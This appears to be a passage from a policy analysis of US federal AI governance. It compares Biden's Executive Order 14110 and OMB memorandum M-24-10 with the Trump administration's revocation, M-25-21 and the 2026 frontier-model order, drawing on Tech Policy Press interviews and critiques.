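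The argument about adoption is strong, since a voluntary label cannot identify people who choose not to use it. The charge that the administration overlooked open-source models is only partly fair. Section 4.6 ordered a public consultation on powerful models whose weights anyone can download, including the risk that users would remove their safeguards, and section 4.5 asked for ways to stop generators from producing the sexual images that worried the authors. But both sections only requested study, and the order did not explain how watermarking could work when a user controls the model.

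### Hendrix's interviews in 2024

Hendrix returned to the order in June 2024, when he interviewed Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, before a conference on public uses of AI. His questions in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (Hendrix, 2024) were mostly about AI's effects on society. He described a nurses' union advocate who feared that AI was turning nurses almost into gig workers, ticking boxes on a screen instead of using their own judgment. Prabhakar agreed that some employers' surveillance could "dehumanize jobs" and said workers had to help decide how AI entered the workplace.

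Hendrix also asked whether NIST had enough "muscle" for its new work. This mattered for model safety because the reporting duty depended on NIST's guidance for red-team tests and the Commerce Department had put its new AI Safety Institute there. Prabhakar said the institute had a starting budget but would need much more, and she blamed Republican spending caps for a large cut in federal research. She said data centres still used a fairly small part of the country's electricity and that forecasts of their growth were very uncertain. Hendrix's last question, which he called "slightly pointed", was whether Silicon Valley's interests counted for too much in how people imagined the future. Without answering yes or no, she said the public mood had swung from trusting technology to nearly the opposite, and that what mattered was the choices people in the companies made.

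When Hendrix asked what was next on her agenda, the president's science adviser said that a year earlier people had wondered which harm from generative AI would be the first to appear on a massive scale. She believed they now knew it was "online degradation, especially of women and girls", through fake intimate images. She gave no figures. Deepfakes had also been on Barrett's list seven months before.

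The order had little force on this problem, so the administration relied on persuasion. Prabhakar said it had called on companies to act, such as payment processors that did not enforce their own terms barring such transactions. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that, by October, AI developers had made voluntary commitments to curb the images and the Justice Department had funded a helpline for victims.

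Prabhakar also compared AI to medicines before clinical trials. She said people need to know whether a model is safe and effective enough for a particular use, and that giving medical advice is a very different use from thinking up poems. This standard is closer to the Blueprint's test than to a threshold based on computing power. Hendrix did not ask her about that threshold or about weapons.

A month earlier he had interviewed two civil rights advocates, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS. They discussed a Senate working group's AI roadmap, released hours before the interview, rather than the executive order. Tech Policy Press has published the audio of *Making Civil Rights a Priority in US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), but the transcript is still listed as forthcoming.

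### Frontier rules in later coverage

No contributor appears to have written a defence of the order's frontier-model provisions for Tech Policy Press. The subject became much more prominent there after the order was revoked. In June 2026, Lennett (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the oversight under Trump's new order in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

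*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) comes closest to supporting Biden's approach. It was written after badly designed company experiments led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites. The models involved were still in development or testing, so rules that begin when a company releases a product would have come too late. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 began earlier, when a company planned its training. It would have given officials some information about such models before release, but no power to stop the experiments.

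## Rules for the government's own use of AI, before and after the revocation

A president has limited power over software companies but can tell federal agencies how to run their own systems. In 2022 the White House did not know clearly what those systems were. Trump had ordered agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI, and Engler told Hendrix that they had done so "very, very sparsely". The lists left out who had built a system, what outcome it predicted, what its risks were, and whom to contact about a mistake. Venkatasubramanian added that large agencies often had AI buried so deep that they did not know they were using it.

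Hendrix asked whether an agency could also keep a system off the list by not calling it AI. "Yes. Absolutely," Venkatasubramanian replied. Engler said officials could claim that AI meant neural networks and therefore didn't include decision trees, which sort cases through a series of if-then questions.

### How M-24-10 worked

M-24-10 closed much of this loophole. OMB took its definition of AI from a defence act and added that no system was too simple to qualify. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that the definition covers the logistic regression models the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks. But it excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The memorandum applies if an agency rejects applicants using a formula learned from past cases, but not if an official wrote the formula by hand, even if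 it makes the same mistakes. The Blueprint's test would have covered both formulas because it was based on effects.

The memorandum also applied to some agencies that the executive order could not cover. It was based partly on two acts of Congress, which define an agency broadly enough to include independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score applications for a disability benefit, and its staff reject most applicants who score below a certain level.

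Each agency had to name a chief AI officer by 27 May 2024. At least 57 agencies had one by July, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The officer was responsible for both promoting AI within the agency and managing its risks, and could exempt a system from the safeguards. This is a clear conflict of interest, although the officer had to report such exemptions to OMB.

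The agency then had to include the model in its public inventory, with a plain-language description. From 2024, the inventory also had to identify which systems affected rights or safety, what risks they posed, and how the agency was managing those risks. These additions filled some of the gaps Engler had complained about. The 2024 inventories listed more than 2,000 uses of AI across the government, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide.

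Next, the agency had to classify the model. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a particular person's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed uses it presumed to be in each class. The safety list included controlling dams, the rights list included screening tenants, and both included medical diagnosis. Decisions about eligibility for critical government services were on the rights list, so the benefits model was presumed to be rights-impacting. The chief AI officer could overturn that presumption after a written risk assessment, for example by finding that caseworkers gave the score little weight.

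If the model stayed in the class, the agency had to write an impact assessment stating what the model was for, showing its expected benefit with measurements where possible, and explaining why AI would do the job better than the alternatives. The assessment also had to cover the quality of the data and the people most likely to suffer from errors. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model.

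The agency also had to test the model in realistic conditions and compare its performance across demographic groups. Suppose it tests the model on 2,000 past applicants whom experts judged eligible, half of them aged 60 or over. The model wrongly rejects 40 of the 1,000 younger applicants (4%) and 100 of the 1,000 older ones (10%). Staff find that it marks down paper applications, which older people submit more often, so paper has become a proxy for age. If 20,000 eligible older people apply each year, the six-point gap means 1,200 extra wrongful rejections.

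The agency would have had to reduce that gap, perhaps by sending every paper application to a caseworker. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. Someone who had not helped develop the model had to review the assessment and test results. The agency also had to consult the people affected, monitor the model in use, and repeat the real-world test at least once a year.

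Under the memorandum, agencies had to tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision. Where practicable, they also had to offer those applicants a review by a person and let applicants opt out of the model. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used only to detect fraud, such as a similar model that flagged suspicious claims.

If the agency missed the 1 December deadline, it had to stop using the model until it complied. Before 15 October, it could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. The applicant could not enforce any of this in court, because the memorandum created no rights for the public, so OMB and the agency's own officials were responsible for enforcing the requirements.

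Friedler and Selbst show that many of these requirements came directly from the Blueprint. M-24-10 repeats, almost word for word, its recommendation of "timely human consideration and remedy" through a "fallback and escalation system". The article discloses that Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she has an interest in showing that they mattered, but the borrowing is obvious when the texts are compared. Privacy was the main omission. The article cites anecdotal evidence that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify inside government.

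### Waivers and the national security exemption

A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system on the grounds that meeting it would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad enough that an agency with a backlog of disability claims might argue that switching off its model would leave people waiting months for money. The officer had to put the reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days, and recertify the waiver each year. The agency also had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

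The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, welcomed the safeguards but objected to agencies' "expansive discretion" to avoid them. The ACLU was concerned about a separate exception for sensitive law enforcement information, because police use of facial recognition and predictive software had often caused harm.

M-24-10 did not cover AI used as part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices for their other AI either, though OMB encouraged them to. The Defense Department had to follow them outside national security systems, but it could report totals instead of listing each use.

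Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center was among the exemption's critics. According to OMB (2024), which responded to comments on the draft, several commenters feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose. They were particularly concerned about law enforcement and immigration. Software that assesses the risk posed by visa applicants, for example, would normally count as rights-impacting, but none of M-24-10's safeguards would apply if an agency treated it as part of a national security system. Commenters also asked what would happen to systems shared by civilian and intelligence agencies.

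OMB kept the exclusion and said that other policies governed these systems, including a national security memorandum that Biden's order had called for. The good reasons for keeping details of a weapons system secret do not justify exempting an immigration tool from tests for accuracy or bias. It was also harder to check an exemption than a waiver, because M-24-10 did not require agencies to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption.

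### What Tech Policy Press published on the guidance

Tech Policy Press appears to have published little about M-24-10 itself. The draft came out on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and Patlan and Lau (2023) reported it in *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Tech Policy Press' *December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024) listed advocacy groups that had commented on the draft, including the Brennan Center and the ACLU, and noted that many of them wanted stronger minimum practices and had concerns about national security. The roundup did not endorse these views.

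Tech Policy Press' *A Big Week for AI Policy in the Biden Administration* summarised the final memorandum and its broader implications for AI regulation. It quoted an article for the outlet by Janet Haven of Data & Society, who called the memorandum "an important stance" and looked beyond the agencies to other branches of government. Haven had also praised the Blueprint, and her organisation had commented on the draft guidance, so she was an informed supporter.

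### Revocation and replacement

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 left M-24-10 in place. Three days later he gave OMB 60 days to revise it, and on 3 April OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21. The Biden safeguards had been compulsory for only four months. An agency that had obtained a full one-year extension would never have had to comply with them.

Friedler and Selbst expected a complete overhaul of the rules but found "a surprising degree of continuity". Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, publish inventories, test consequential systems before using them, and stop using systems that did not comply. The definition of AI stayed the same. People affected by a decision could still seek a remedy or appeal, and agencies still had to publish their waivers and the reasons for them, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement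 by Federal Agencies*. Friedler and Selbst attribute the continuity partly to statutes that required OMB to issue guidance, and partly to the practical need for a document that turns general principles into instructions. Some officials had also worked on AI policy in more than one administration.

The cuts mostly affected individuals' protections:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
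| Classes of AI | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One "high-impact" class |
| Testing and impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Stopping non-compliant AI | Required | Required |
| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required | Removed |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Required where practicable | Removed |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Identify possible violations of civil rights law and take "appropriate" steps |

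OMB also dropped education and the integrity of elections from the list of uses it presumed to be high-impact.

Under the new rules, the disability agency still has to test its model and offer an appeal. But the memorandum no longer requires it to tell rejected applicants that a model was involved. Applicants who do not know a model was involved are unlikely to ask whether it misread a scanned form, so removing the notice requirement also weakens the right of appeal that OMB kept.

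The change on discrimination is harder to judge. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that OMB may have cut some passages because they were repetitive. They think the changes on discrimination were probably deliberate, since the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared. The administration also rejects the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. The model that marked down paper applications had this kind of fault. Officials could find the disparity during testing, decide that it was not illegal discrimination, and leave it uncorrected.

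Friedler's role in the Biden memorandum matters more here than in the comparison of texts, because she and Selbst are inferring other people's motives. But the administration's public position on disparate impact makes their reading the more likely one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reached a harsher conclusion. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen argued that the government, as one of the largest buyers of AI, had a responsibility to set a standard for the companies that make it.

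### The case for the revocation

Supporters of the revocation argued that Biden's rules slowed an industry in which the United States needed to stay ahead. Trump's January 2025 order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote prosperity, security and "human flourishing". The White House (2025) presented the April memorandum as part of removing barriers to American leadership, and said the government had to use American innovation to serve the public better. Trump's later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits growth and investment in the industry to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers and researchers.

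The argument has some force for the agencies. M-24-10 ran to 34 pages and set nine minimum practices for both classes of AI, plus six more for systems that affected rights. A small agency might reasonably have decided that a useful tool was not worth the paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists had found in *Emerging Technology* that AI guidance on top of existing procurement rules could be hard for agencies and their suppliers to navigate. That is a reason to simplify the rules, and OMB did so.

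It is much less convincing as an account of how Biden's policies affected developers. Some developers had to file reports, but none needed permission to release a model. The 2026 order gives no example of a project that the old rules held back. OMB also kept most of the safeguards for government AI, which suggests the administration did not see them as the main obstacle.

### Nelson and Overton on what followed

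Hendrix interviewed Alondra Nelson in March 2025, after the revocation but before OMB had replaced M-24-10. In his introduction, he wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was "gutting federal agencies" with the stated aim of replacing key functions with AI. He asked Nelson to imagine a change of administration in five years, and said the answer clearly wouldn't be to remove AI from government entirely.

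"That's never been the answer," Nelson replied. She said the Biden administration had wanted "more AI in more agencies", along with more staff who understood it, and had hoped to use the government's purchasing power to encourage better products. M-24-10 supports her account. It directed agencies to increase their capacity to adopt AI and required the largest ones to publish plans for removing obstacles to its use. The disagreement with Trump was therefore more about the conditions for using AI than about whether agencies should use it. Nelson feared that by 2030 the government would have more AI and "less information and accountability".

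She also saw a possible point of agreement with the Trump administration, which had complained of ideological bias in AI. She hoped this concern might help it understand people who had long worried about other kinds of bias, since some of the technical causes were the same. The memorandum OMB issued less than three weeks later was not encouraging, because it did not include the word "bias".

Hendrix then asked how a future government could "walk back" its commercial relationships, its data practices, and its workers' dependence on the new systems. He thought this would take time and described it as part of restoring democracy to the federal government. Nelson agreed that earlier choices would constrain later ones, but thought institutions could adapt quickly, as the abrupt changes then under way had shown. She said changes affecting civil rights and civil liberties had to be demanded, however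 hard they were.

Hendrix's concern seems better founded than Nelson's optimism. A president can cancel a policy in a day, but an agency cannot easily go back once it has dismissed its caseworkers and moved its records into a supplier's software. To address part of this problem, M-24-10 recommended that agencies keep enough rights over their data to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, but it did not include this among the minimum practices.

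The outlet later covered a more severe criticism of the policy change. In January 2026, Hendrix interviewed Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, about a forthcoming paper. According to Hendrix's (2026) summary, *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* argues that the administration's AI policy fits its broader efforts to advance ethnonationalism, the idea that a nation belongs to a particular ethnic group. Overton reasons that the administration eliminated safeguards against algorithmic bias and recast work on the problem as an ideological threat to innovation, and that unregulated systems then tend to reproduce existing racial inequality.

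The outlet has published the audio but still lists the transcript as forthcoming. The word "eliminated" is too strong for the rules on the government's own AI, because agencies must still look for violations of civil rights law. Overton's claim about the direction of the changes is better supported. The charge of ethnonationalism depends on the administration's wider record, so comparing two OMB memorandums cannot settle it.

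By contrast, the outlet's own report on the replacement was brief. *April 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described M-25-21 and a companion memorandum on procurement as "updated" OMB memos.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 again addressed the most capable models, but more narrowly than Biden's order had. It told officials to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biden's definition had also covered weapons and loss of human control.

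The voluntary review lasts up to 30 days and takes place before developers release a covered model to other trusted partners. Developers can work with officials to choose those partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for cybersecurity.

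The order does not mention civil rights, discrimination or privacy. It revived some government review of frontier models without the protections for workers, tenants and patients that accompanied such review in Biden's order. M-25-21's safeguards for government AI do not depend on the newer order.

Tech Policy Press covered the order the same day in a news report by Lennett, the managing editor, that focused on how the order had changed. The White House had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The draft would have allowed up to 90 days for government access instead of 30.

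Lennett quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". He also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who doubted that the scheme was really voluntary and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Lennett wrote that the order's effect would depend on the details. His report did not discuss the absence of civil rights protections.
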